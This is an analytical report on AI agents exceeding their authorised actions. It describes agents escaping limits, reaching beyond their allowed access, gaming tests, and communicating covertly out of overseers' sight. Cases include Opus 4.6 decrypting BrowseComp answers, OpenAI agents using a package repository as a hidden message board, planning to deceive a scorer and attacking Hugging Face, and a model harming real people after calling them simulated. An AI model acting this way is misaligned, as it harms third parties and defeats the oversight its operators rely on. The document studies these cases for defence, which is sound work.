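Researchers can use similar tools to look for signs that a model represents its own action as forbidden. These tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for patterns that tend to accompany a particular concept. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that early versions of that model escaped sandboxes, stole credentials and covered up rule violations. The researchers found that patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes.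 Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for the user's sake, and is aware at the time that they are transgressive.

If this is right, ignorance does not explain those actions, and more explicit warnings may do little to prevent them. The variable with the dismissal threat also suggests this, though it is only one case and nobody has published the model's internal states for it. Activations show that information is present in the model, but it is harder to show what the model does with it. The concept of a violation might be active simply because the model has read a warning. Such a signal is most convincing if it appears when the operator forbids an action and disappears when the operator approves it.

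Experiments by the AISI provide evidence that does not depend on activations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. They ran the model in simulated versions of the situation and also asked it directly about the scope of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem also appeared in models from other companies, but it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

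The model often justified its actions by concluding that its targets were part of the simulation, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues consider invalid. In its review of the four earlier incidents, Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The company calls this "biased reasoning" and lists it alongside recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It considers these instances more serious than the behaviour described in its previous system cards.

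A model that sincerely believed its targets were simulated would not think it was harming anyone, so it is unclear how this belief fits with the claim that models know they are crossing a line. The model may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it while pursuing a goal, much as a person may rationalise a convenient decision. Alternatively, asking the model directly may change its answer by drawing attention to the possibility of harm. Järviniemi and colleagues' result is compatible with both explanations, which may apply to different runs.

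The distinction affects how far operators can rely on an agent's written reasoning. If an agent writes that it took its targets to be simulated, an operator may dismiss the episode as an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. An agent at work might similarly reason that a token was there for it to use, as Steinberger argued in defence of his own agent.

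If a model judges harm more accurately when asked directly than when acting, a harness could ask a separate copy of the model whether a risky command would cause harm before running it. This would help only with commands the harness flags as risky, and a call to an undocumented function may look routine.

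## Evaluations in which agents studied the test itself

Agents with web access can recognise a test and also investigate how it works. The scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, is software like any other tool. Test-makers often publish a paper about it, and sometimes its code. An agent that reads this material may learn of a way to pass that the operator overlooked. It may also expect the scorer to have features that the operator's version lacks.

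In an early case of an agent exploiting its test, in 2024, OpenAI tried its o1 model on hacking exercises. One target failed to start because of a fault in the set-up. The model explored the network, found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software managing the exercise, and used that access to get the answer. In two cases from 2026, agents also used material the test-makers had published.

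### How Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in two setups. In one, a single agent searched the web, opened pages and ran code. In the other, a coordinating agent could only start subagents, which searched the web and ran code.

In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had twice obtained an answer by working out which test it was taking. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, one run began with an ordinary search in twelve languages that used about 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. After hundreds of failed searches, the model inferred from the oddly specific question that it might come from a test. It went through a list of known tests, ruled out GAIA after checking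 122 sample questions, and eventually settled on BrowseComp.

Encrypted answers to BrowseComp were online, and the test's published code contained the key. The model wrote a program to decrypt the answers. In one of the two cases it confirmed the decrypted answer with a normal web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

Web search, the published code and the ability to run programs reveal the answers only when combined, so an operator could have known every tool on the agent's list without foreseeing the result.

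The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed, usually because it could not open the encrypted file or get past a login. In four cases, it switched from looking for the answer to looking for the test and never gave a usable reply. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. A test with a much lower token limit would probably have ended before the model changed its approach.

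### What the BrowseComp rates count

Anthropic corrected its published scores on 6 March, after an improved check for cheating flagged more cases.

| | Multi-agent | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended solutions flagged | 11 | 3 |
| Share of 1,266 problems | 0.87% | 0.24% |
| Score before correction | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Score after correction | 86.57% | 83.73% |

The two rates cover every unintended solution that the improved check flagged, since 11/1,266 is 0.87% and 3/1,266 is 0.24%. The Decoder instead presents them as measures of how often the model tried to identify the test. The model identified the test and decrypted the answers in only two cases, or 0.16%. Most of the other flagged solutions presumably came from answers leaked onto ordinary web pages, since Anthropic mentions removing leaks before rerunning the problems. If the failed attempts came from the same pass through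 the questions, the model pursued the decryption strategy on 18 of 1,266 problems, or about 1.4%.

The multi-agent rate is 3.7 times the single-agent rate, perhaps because several subagents run more searches and so find more leaked material. The counts are too small to be sure the difference is real. If both set-ups were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6% of the time (2 × 470/16,384). The set-ups also had different token limits and reasoning settings, and the single-agent count covers only cases that an earlier check had missed.

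Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 multi-agent problems. The model answered eight correctly, so it could often solve them in the intended way. Both scores fell by the equivalent of three problems, which hardly affects the model's standing on the test.

### Whether the model broke a rule

Anthropic does not consider the episode an alignment failure, because it had not restricted how the model could search. One could also fairly object that the key was in public code, which the model, like anyone else, could read without a stolen password. Encryption with a published key prevents accidental reading but not deliberate decryption.

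The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the behaviour more harshly, as misuse. But the entry's text is AI-generated and adds no evidence.

Decrypting the answers was in the reachable set R and broke no stated rule, but it was almost certainly outside the authorised set A. Anthropic wanted to measure web research and had already blocked some sources. When it learned how the model had got its solutions, it marked them as wrong or reran the problems. The model also had evidence of what its operator would want, because it had concluded that the question came from a test, and test-makers encrypt answers so that test-takers will not use them. The lack of a rule therefore only partly excuses the model.

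### A package repository that carried messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack relied on stolen credentials and flaws in other people's software. The communication began more innocently, through a function of a software installation tool that every agent was already allowed to use.

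Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is by two staff members of the outside evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI gave them no direct internet access. They needed to install programs, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package repository that fetches software from public sources and stores it. Many agents shared this copy. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another. Agents could see what others had requested. The minimal permissions needed to install a package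 also let them create folders, whose names could serve as messages.

Creating folders is an ordinary feature of such software, and the maker's manual may well cover it. But OpenAI was relying on a description of the agents as isolated, which didn't mention messaging, so for OpenAI messaging was outside the documented set D. Messaging was also an unguarded function, since nobody had designed a messaging service. It arose because the agents shared storage with nothing to keep them apart.

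### What OpenAI knew before July

Agents had used Artifactory this way since May. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found similar notes and began adding their own. The agents used credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages, and did not need to exploit a vulnerability.

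Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised board, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. Heavy use by agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased the messages, and restricted the requests that agents could make. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the board's significance.

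One team had seen the function in May, but the people who decided how to respond in July had not understood what it allowed, so it is hard to say whether "the operator" knew about it.

Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon. The new repository contained none of the old notes, but OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases, and thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to the agents in July. The agents seem to have drawn on what they learned in training as well as on exploration, and deleting a message board does not remove that learning.

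The same review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools in unintended ways. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

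### From one request to hundreds of agents

Wijk and colleagues trace the main July board to an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. It discovered that it could create folders and tested what it could do with them. About seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask other agents for help. Discovery and use are unusually easy to tell apart in this log, and a monitor that looked only for messages would have missed the discovery.

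Other agents had made the same discovery independently, starting a smaller board on the same repository about five hours earlier. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the main board. That percentage doesn't measure how often agents find the board on their own, because each message made it easier for the next agent to find. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied also came from agents that interacted with the board, so they provide little evidence about agents that overlooked or avoided it.

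Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had not realised were impossible. An ExploitGym agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. It is supposed to do so through one particular flaw, but the test's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks that flaw cannot lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The figures may differ because some models reached a correct answer by an unintended route, or because the creators' estimate is too high.

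Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198 unsolved tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board when the intended method failed. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when allowed to reason for longer. Time may explain part of the effect, since an agent that solves its task early has fewer hours to come across the board.

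The attack began with a search for information. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers disclose data. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, hundreds more joined, eventually bringing the total to about 700. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours took part. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

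The agents often recognised that this was outside their task, but such concerns rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering.

No agent alerted a person. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no user to tell and did not look for another route. Agents did readily report their discoveries to one another. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

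### The check that OpenAI had not built

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would also examine each agent's transcript to see how it had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented this check. The two rules were:

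- What the agents believed: pass ⇔ correct flag and intended method
- What OpenAI had set up: pass ⇔ correct flag

An agent with an impossible task could pass under the first rule only by deceiving the scorer, but it had already done enough to pass under the second. The agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist because they had misunderstood the test.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) writes that METR and Redwood told Fortune that "nearly all" of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately. Wijk and colleagues give a more cautious estimate in their report. They think that projects to mislead the evaluation accounted for most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

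In most of the cases so far, a tool could do something that its documentation omitted. The ExploitGym paper misled agents in the opposite way, by describing a feature that was missing from the version of the test they were taking. Similarly, the invented make_report manual lists an e-mail feature that the installed version does not have. Such mismatches also make agents harder to predict. Someone who knew how OpenAI's scorer worked, but not what the agents had read, would have wrongly expected them to submit their flags immediately.

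An agent can correct a mistaken belief about most tools by making a call and reading the response. It can't do this with a scorer, which runs after the agent has submitted its answer and stopped. The board gave agents a partial way around this. Some agents with little time left agreed to run risky experiments that, once their own runs had ended, would send the other agents information about the scoring process. One experiment revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but none that Wijk and colleagues describe revealed that the check was missing.

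The agents' belief was reasonable. OpenAI's instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. This warning gives an agent a good reason to solve a solvable task properly, but it can make deception more likely when the agent believes the task is impossible and so sees no permitted way to complete it.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

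OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of deceiving it. To investigate this, the investigators had AI agents label the reasons given in 100 transcripts from agents that joined during the busiest hour. A transcript could receive several labels, and the table shows the most relevant ones.

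| Stated reason for joining | Transcripts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, so the counts alone do not settle the disagreement. When the labelling agent had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. This split is also uncertain because a record of another agent's attempt could both contain a solution and show how the scorer had treated it. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

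Wijk and colleagues' account seems more likely for most participants, because the agents could already generate correct flags two days before the attack. They had little need to steal answers but still had to explain where their flags came from. Some participants, though, probably did want a solution that used the intended flaw.

If the agents had known there was no check, many might have submitted their flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have had inflated test scores, and the attack might have been smaller or never happened. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the agents with accurate information about the scorer.

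### How METR and Redwood investigated

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They interviewed nine researchers and received a copy of the board's contents, about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, they counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items they could not classify exactly.

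They also read transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, they picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They could initially trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and could trace roughly a quarter.

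OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. Some overlapped with the earlier set, and the total came to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent in the set. They conclude that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity (exact 95% interval 94.6% to almost 100%) and that the transcripts capture slightly more than 90% of it (86% to 97%). The final collection is nearly complete for this board, but a report based on the earlier transcripts could have missed most of what happened.

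Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents overlooked data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

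GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, where about 5% of the agents ran on it. The other 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests, so the records require some caution.

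These limits affect some findings more than others. The message count comes largely from the structure of the entries, so it should be fairly reliable. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack depends on a model's classification of their transcripts, although both companies' records confirm that the attack took place. The agents' motives are the least certain, because someone has to interpret what the agents wrote.

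### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These did not include how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were also not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. But Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute has disclosed an incident of its own.

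OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also withheld some figures about the agents' budgets and the research model's training.

Some critics argue that the investigators should have refused these terms. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the repository was replaced on 6 July. In that transcript, the agent had already found a message board and was reading instructions from another agent. Without the earlier records, the critics say, nobody can explain how the coordination began.

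This is a good objection to any claim about the incident's origins, for which OpenAI's own report remains the main source. It is weaker against the findings for 7 to 13 July. The investigators say that causes were outside their scope, and OpenAI provided much more data after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment beyond the credits, and state that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that were important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction.

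Forlini's narrower complaint is that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents and did not respond to a question about it. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, but the exact wording could help show where the agents' mistaken belief came from. If the prompt described a check of the agents' transcripts, OpenAI itself had told them about a feature it had not built. If it only warned generally against other methods, the agents probably took the details from the published paper.

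## Why operators find such agents hard to predict and limit

OpenAI let its agents use a package repository without realising that folder names in it could carry messages. Operators of much simpler tools can make the same mistake, because it follows from the usual way of deciding what an agent may do:

1. The operator reads the tool descriptions and manuals, and judges how risky the listed functions are. These make up D, the documented actions.
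2. The agent can carry out anything in R, the reachable actions, whether or not anyone has listed it.
3. R usually contains actions that D lacks.
4. The operator's approvals and tests therefore cover the wrong set. The danger lies in R minus A, the reachable actions the operator would refuse, but the review has covered only the part of it that is also in D.

A company that approves the hypothetical make_report tool based on its description also approves export_to, the unlisted parameter that can send the sales table to any address. The company didn't know export_to existed, so it never judged whether the parameter was safe.

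This argument does not show that agents usually do harm. Many unlisted actions are harmless or welcome, and an agent generally has to find an unlisted action before it can use it deliberately. An operator can also use a sandbox to limit R without knowing everything R contains. But a favourable review of D is weak evidence about what the agent will do with the rest of R.

Tests have a similar gap. *SNARE* (2026) describes a system that builds test scenarios for coding agents from 24 patterns of unauthorised action, drawn from security standards, real incidents and earlier studies. According to the paper, an agent can exceed what the user authorised at any step and the task can still pass as complete, so a test that checks only the finished work would miss it. Known patterns are a good basis for testing an agent's general conduct, but they cannot include an unlisted parameter in one company's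 reporting tool.

### What one unlisted operation adds

Suppose an agent has 12 operations and can call them in any order, with repeats. There are 12 sequences of one step, 12² = 144 of two steps and 12³ = 1,728 of three, which makes 1,884 sequences of up to three steps. If the tools turn out to have a thirteenth operation, the total becomes 13 + 169 + 2,197 = 2,379. The extra operation adds 495 sequences, an increase of 26%, while lengthening the list of operations by only 8%.

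All 495 new sequences contain the thirteenth operation, so an operator who had tested all 1,884 original sequences would have tested none of them. The untested share grows with the length of the task. About 55% of sequences of up to ten steps contain the thirteenth operation, and agents often take far more than ten steps.

These counts exaggerate the practical problem because most sequences achieve nothing, an agent does not choose among them at random, and a tester can treat many of them as equivalent. But they also understate it by ignoring the different values each operation accepts. For example, cancelling one's own reservation and cancelling a stranger's are the same operation with a different identifier.

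### What 300 clean test runs allow

An operator might instead run the agent many times and see whether it finds any undocumented functions. Suppose it finds none in 300 runs. If the runs are independent and the chance of a discovery in each is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, which is the 95% upper limit on the discovery rate. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n runs without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

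If an agent makes no discoveries in 300 test runs, the operator still cannot rule out a discovery rate of 1%, which would produce about 100 discoveries in 10,000 sessions. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 test runs without a discovery. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the testers would have to recognise any discovery.

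The calculation assumes that what happens in one session does not change the chances in the next. Agents can break this assumption by saving what they learn in their working notes, and agents that read a shared file can pick up discoveries they would never have made themselves.

Suppose the chance of a fresh discovery is only one in 10,000 per session. A test of 300 runs would miss it 97% of the time. Without shared notes, 10,000 sessions would contain one discovery on average. Now suppose that the agent records the function in a note, and that every later session reads the note and uses the function. The expected number of affected sessions is then the sum, over all N sessions, of the chance that someone has made the discovery by session k:

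Σ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ], for k = 1 to N

With p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, the expected number of affected sessions is about 3,700. There is a 37% chance that no session is affected, but one early discovery can affect nearly all of them. Real agents would not read and act on every note, so 3,700 is an extreme case. Even so, a test that wipes the agent's memory between runs can accurately measure how often agents make fresh discoveries but greatly underestimate how often they use them. A better test would let notes accumulate over a series of sessions and count the whole series as one run, though 300 runs would then require many more sessions.

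Long tasks are difficult to test for similar reasons. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) discusses a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before giving its own staff wider use of the model as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only in later internal use, and Anthropic had found it hard to test long tasks on networked systems thoroughly in that time. The paper concludes that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control, and it favours releasing a model in stages and renewing its authorisation periodically. This seems right for undocumented functions too, since new tools and saved notes can change R after the original approval.

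### Whether this is an old software problem

Security specialists could fairly reply that people have always found functions that software makers didn't advertise. Hyrum's law holds that once a program has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. For example, if make_report has always listed products in alphabetical order, some customer's spreadsheet will eventually rely on that order. The makers may find out only when they change the order and the customer complains.

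A "confused deputy" is a program that holds authority for one purpose and misuses it on behalf of someone else. In the standard example, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder so that it could record usage statistics. A user asked it to save output under the name of a billing file in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to change.

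The gym's booking server fits this description well. It had the authority to cancel any reservation and used it for a caller who was entitled to cancel only his own. The case of Anthropic's model posting to Slack with a user's token fits less well, because nobody had tricked the model into misusing the authority it held for someone else. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) nevertheless extends the idea to agents. It treats every tool an agent can see as authority the agent already holds, and argues that the harness should provide a risky tool only when the next step requires it and the user has authorised it.

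These precedents weaken the claim that undocumented functions are a new kind of danger. But older software often relied on few people bothering to look for its gaps, and agents change that in several ways.

- **Speed.** Bird's agent reported a way past the gym's booking limit within minutes. A member would have needed some technical skill and a free evening.
- **Persistence.** A person who meets an error message often gives up. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between tools with different levels of access. Most sometimes used a more powerful tool than the task needed, and they did so considerably more often after a tool had failed.
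- **Reading skill.** Agents can read source code and long manuals that most users never open, and can use an option from them in the next call.
- **Borrowed credentials.** An ordinary script uses the key its author gave it. An agent may use any key it can read, and other systems will then treat its actions as those of the key's owner.

Hyrum's law applies to systems with many users, but a single agent that tries many variations can explore as widely as a crowd. The operator may have only an afternoon, rather than years, to notice. The weaknesses are familiar, but operators have less reason to hope that nobody will find them.

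### Competing diagnoses

In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) sees the gym case mainly as a warning about weak software. He writes about computer security and had used similar cases as hypothetical examples in talks about "AI genies". He expects AI systems to find and exploit any vulnerability, and concludes that cyber defence must improve very fast.

A single agent won't necessarily use everything available to it. Aikido's agent usually left other members' bookings alone, and Engländer and colleagues' agents often ignored solutions placed in front of them. But the owner of a website that many agents visit has more reason to expect that one of them will find a flaw. If each session has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of 300 independent sessions does is 95%.

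TechRepublic also emphasises the software, saying the gym's weaknesses would be conventional security problems whether a person, a script or an agent made the call. But the missing check explains only why the cancellation was possible, not why it happened. A human member who discovered the flaw might have told the gym or left it alone.

Others would put more weight on permissions. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they can act flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Bird had little choice, because an agent that manages someone's bookings needs to be able to cancel them. This explanation fits Anthropic's internal cases better, since the model could reach credentials it did not need.

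The agent may also misjudge what its user has authorised. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines a user's "effective mandate" as what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. Its graders ask whether such a user would be surprised or annoyed on seeing everything the agent had done. Most people who ask for a better place on a waitlist would be surprised to learn that the agent had removed a stranger from it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe an early version of Mythos Preview that shut down more jobs than it had been asked to, and treat this as a failure of control that can occur without strong evidence of hidden goals.

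Finally, the instructions may have been too vague. Bird asked the agent whether it was possible to move him up the waitlist. One of Schneier's readers treats this as a request to do it, and asks why Bird was alarmed. Bird probably did not want another member to lose out, but there are few harmless ways to move someone up a waitlist before a place becomes free. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges the general difficulty, since people expect agents to fill in missing details themselves but also to control real-world side effects carefully.

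One way to compare these diagnoses is to ask which change would probably have prevented each case.

| Case | Stricter software | Narrower permissions | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's agent cancelled a stranger's waitlist place | Yes, by checking who owned the reservation | Only by taking away all cancellations | Possibly |
| Claude used a colleague's misplaced GitHub token | No, the token was valid | Yes, if the agent could not have read the token | Possibly |
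| Claude set the variable whose name threatened dismissal | Yes, if only certain accounts could set it | Yes, by the same means | Unlikely, given the warning in the name |
| OpenAI's agents left messages in a package repository | Yes, by hiding each agent's folders from the others | Not easily, since installing packages needed the same permissions | Unclear |

No column works for every case. Better judgement is an attractive remedy because it might have prevented all four, but an operator cannot install it and has trouble verifying it. More than one diagnosis can be correct, because an action that causes harm has to be possible, within the agent's permissions and acceptable to the model.

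Deciding who should fix a problem does not settle who is liable for it. Another of Schneier's readers asks whether the model's developer or the user would be legally responsible for an exploit the user would not have authorised. A third predicts that users will bear the blame because the large companies will arrange it. These are opinions from a comment thread, but liability is uncertain. The gym's software made the cancellation possible, Anthropic's model chose it, and Bird had set the agent to work. It seems reasonable to expect the gym's supplier to add the missing check, Anthropic to improve the model, and Bird, like any operator, to be responsible for the access he gave the agent.

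### Server checks and narrow credentials

The most dependable fix for the gym's flaw is a permission check on the server. According to TechRepublic, the software-security organisation OWASP recommends one on every endpoint that accepts an object's identifier and acts on that object. With such a check, the server rejects the request to cancel a stranger's reservation, regardless of the agent's reasoning or goal. The server also needed to enforce the seven-day booking limit.

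A correct check blocks the calls it covers, but the agent's operator usually does not own the server. One of Schneier's readers describes a family friend with no software background who is building his own website for holiday rentals. The reader expects many such sites to go without security updates. Operators should therefore assume that their agents will encounter servers with missing checks.

A server check also accepts any valid credential, so operators need to limit the credentials too. Computer scientists call this least privilege: each program gets only the access its task requires. Surapani and colleagues describe five levels at which it can apply to an agent. Applied to make_report, they would look like this:

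- Tool inventory: whether the agent can see make_report at all.
- Invocation: whether the current step needs a report.
- Argument: which months, files and addresses the call may include.
- Data: how much of the sales table comes back to the model.
- Delegation: whether a helper agent receives more access than its part of the work requires.

Filtering at the argument level is especially useful against undocumented functions. A filter that accepts only the listed parameter, the month, would block export_to even if nobody at the company had heard of it. The operator does not need to know what is in R minus D, because the filter rejects everything not on the list. However, the filter would also block the copy to the company's own archive, which the operator would have approved.

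*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* gives an overview of several systems that limit agents' use of tools. Progent applies written policies to individual tool calls, MiniScope limits authority to the task, and Conseca generates a policy for each task. AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent sees at each step. According to Surapani and colleagues, it also reconstructs and verifies tool interfaces before the agent runs, which could reveal some mismatches between a tool and its description.

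Writing the policy is harder than enforcing it. PAuth derives limits from the wording of the user's request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a request can be ambiguous and that someone could manipulate a prompt to request more access than the user intended. They also criticise the lack of an agreed way to evaluate such systems. A fair test would measure attacks blocked, legitimate calls refused, demands on the user's attention and added delay. Without these measurements, an operator cannot tell whether a system that blocks more attacks is more accurate or just blocks more calls overall.

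Training can also reduce unnecessary use of access. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, defined in advance how much authority was enough for each task. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 1,500 tasks, using programs to check its work and measure any authority it used beyond that limit. They tested it on 500 other tasks over 2,896 episodes.

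| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Excess-authority errors | 4.56% | 0.79% |

Excess-authority errors fell by 83%, but they were below 5% before training, so most of the 34-point rise in safe completions probably came from the model doing more of its tasks correctly. The figures also describe one selected training run, on tasks for which someone had already worked out the necessary authority. If the remaining 0.79% error rate applied to each session of real work, 10,000 sessions would still produce about 79 errors. Tu and Tu recommend this training as an addition to permission gates and sandboxing, not a replacement for them.

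Removing unnecessary access is safer than trusting an agent not to use it, especially where tools sometimes fail. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* suggests that repeated failures lower models' confidence in their less powerful tools. Whatever the cause, an agent that uses only the access it needs in a test where the tools work may try to use broader access during an outage.

### Fewer general tools

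Replacing a command line with a short list of narrow tools makes R much easier to examine and lets the operator state more precisely what each tool should accept.

Removing only part of a general environment limits an agent less than removing all of it. Steinberger's agent, for example, built a substitute when curl was missing. To keep an agent off the web, an operator should block its network access instead of removing particular programs.

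Narrow tools make an agent less useful. In Bechard and colleagues' study, for example, the fixed-list agent could not order an iPad. Exploration also has proven benefits on unfamiliar data. Narrow tools therefore suit repetitive work with serious consequences, such as payments, better than they suit debugging or research. They can also contain undocumented functions, as export_to shows, so even a short list needs checking against the code.

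### Stating what the agent may do

Accurate documentation helps the operator see more of R, but its effect on the agent is harder to judge. An agent that reads a warning against export_to also learns that export_to exists. The evidence on stating the limits of a task is more encouraging.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents given harmless requests did something extra, such as deleting unrelated files. Some prompts stated what the user had authorised. Removing that statement raised the rate of extra actions on Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1% in paired scenarios. The rate rose by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model compared this way.

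The statement may still fail sometimes, even though the observed error rate was zero. The reported p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ matches an exact test in which 13 pairs changed for the worse and none for the better (2 × 0.5¹³ ≈ 0.00024). Thirteen is 17.1% of 76, so there were probably about 76 pairs. By the rule of three, zero errors in 76 runs is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 4%.

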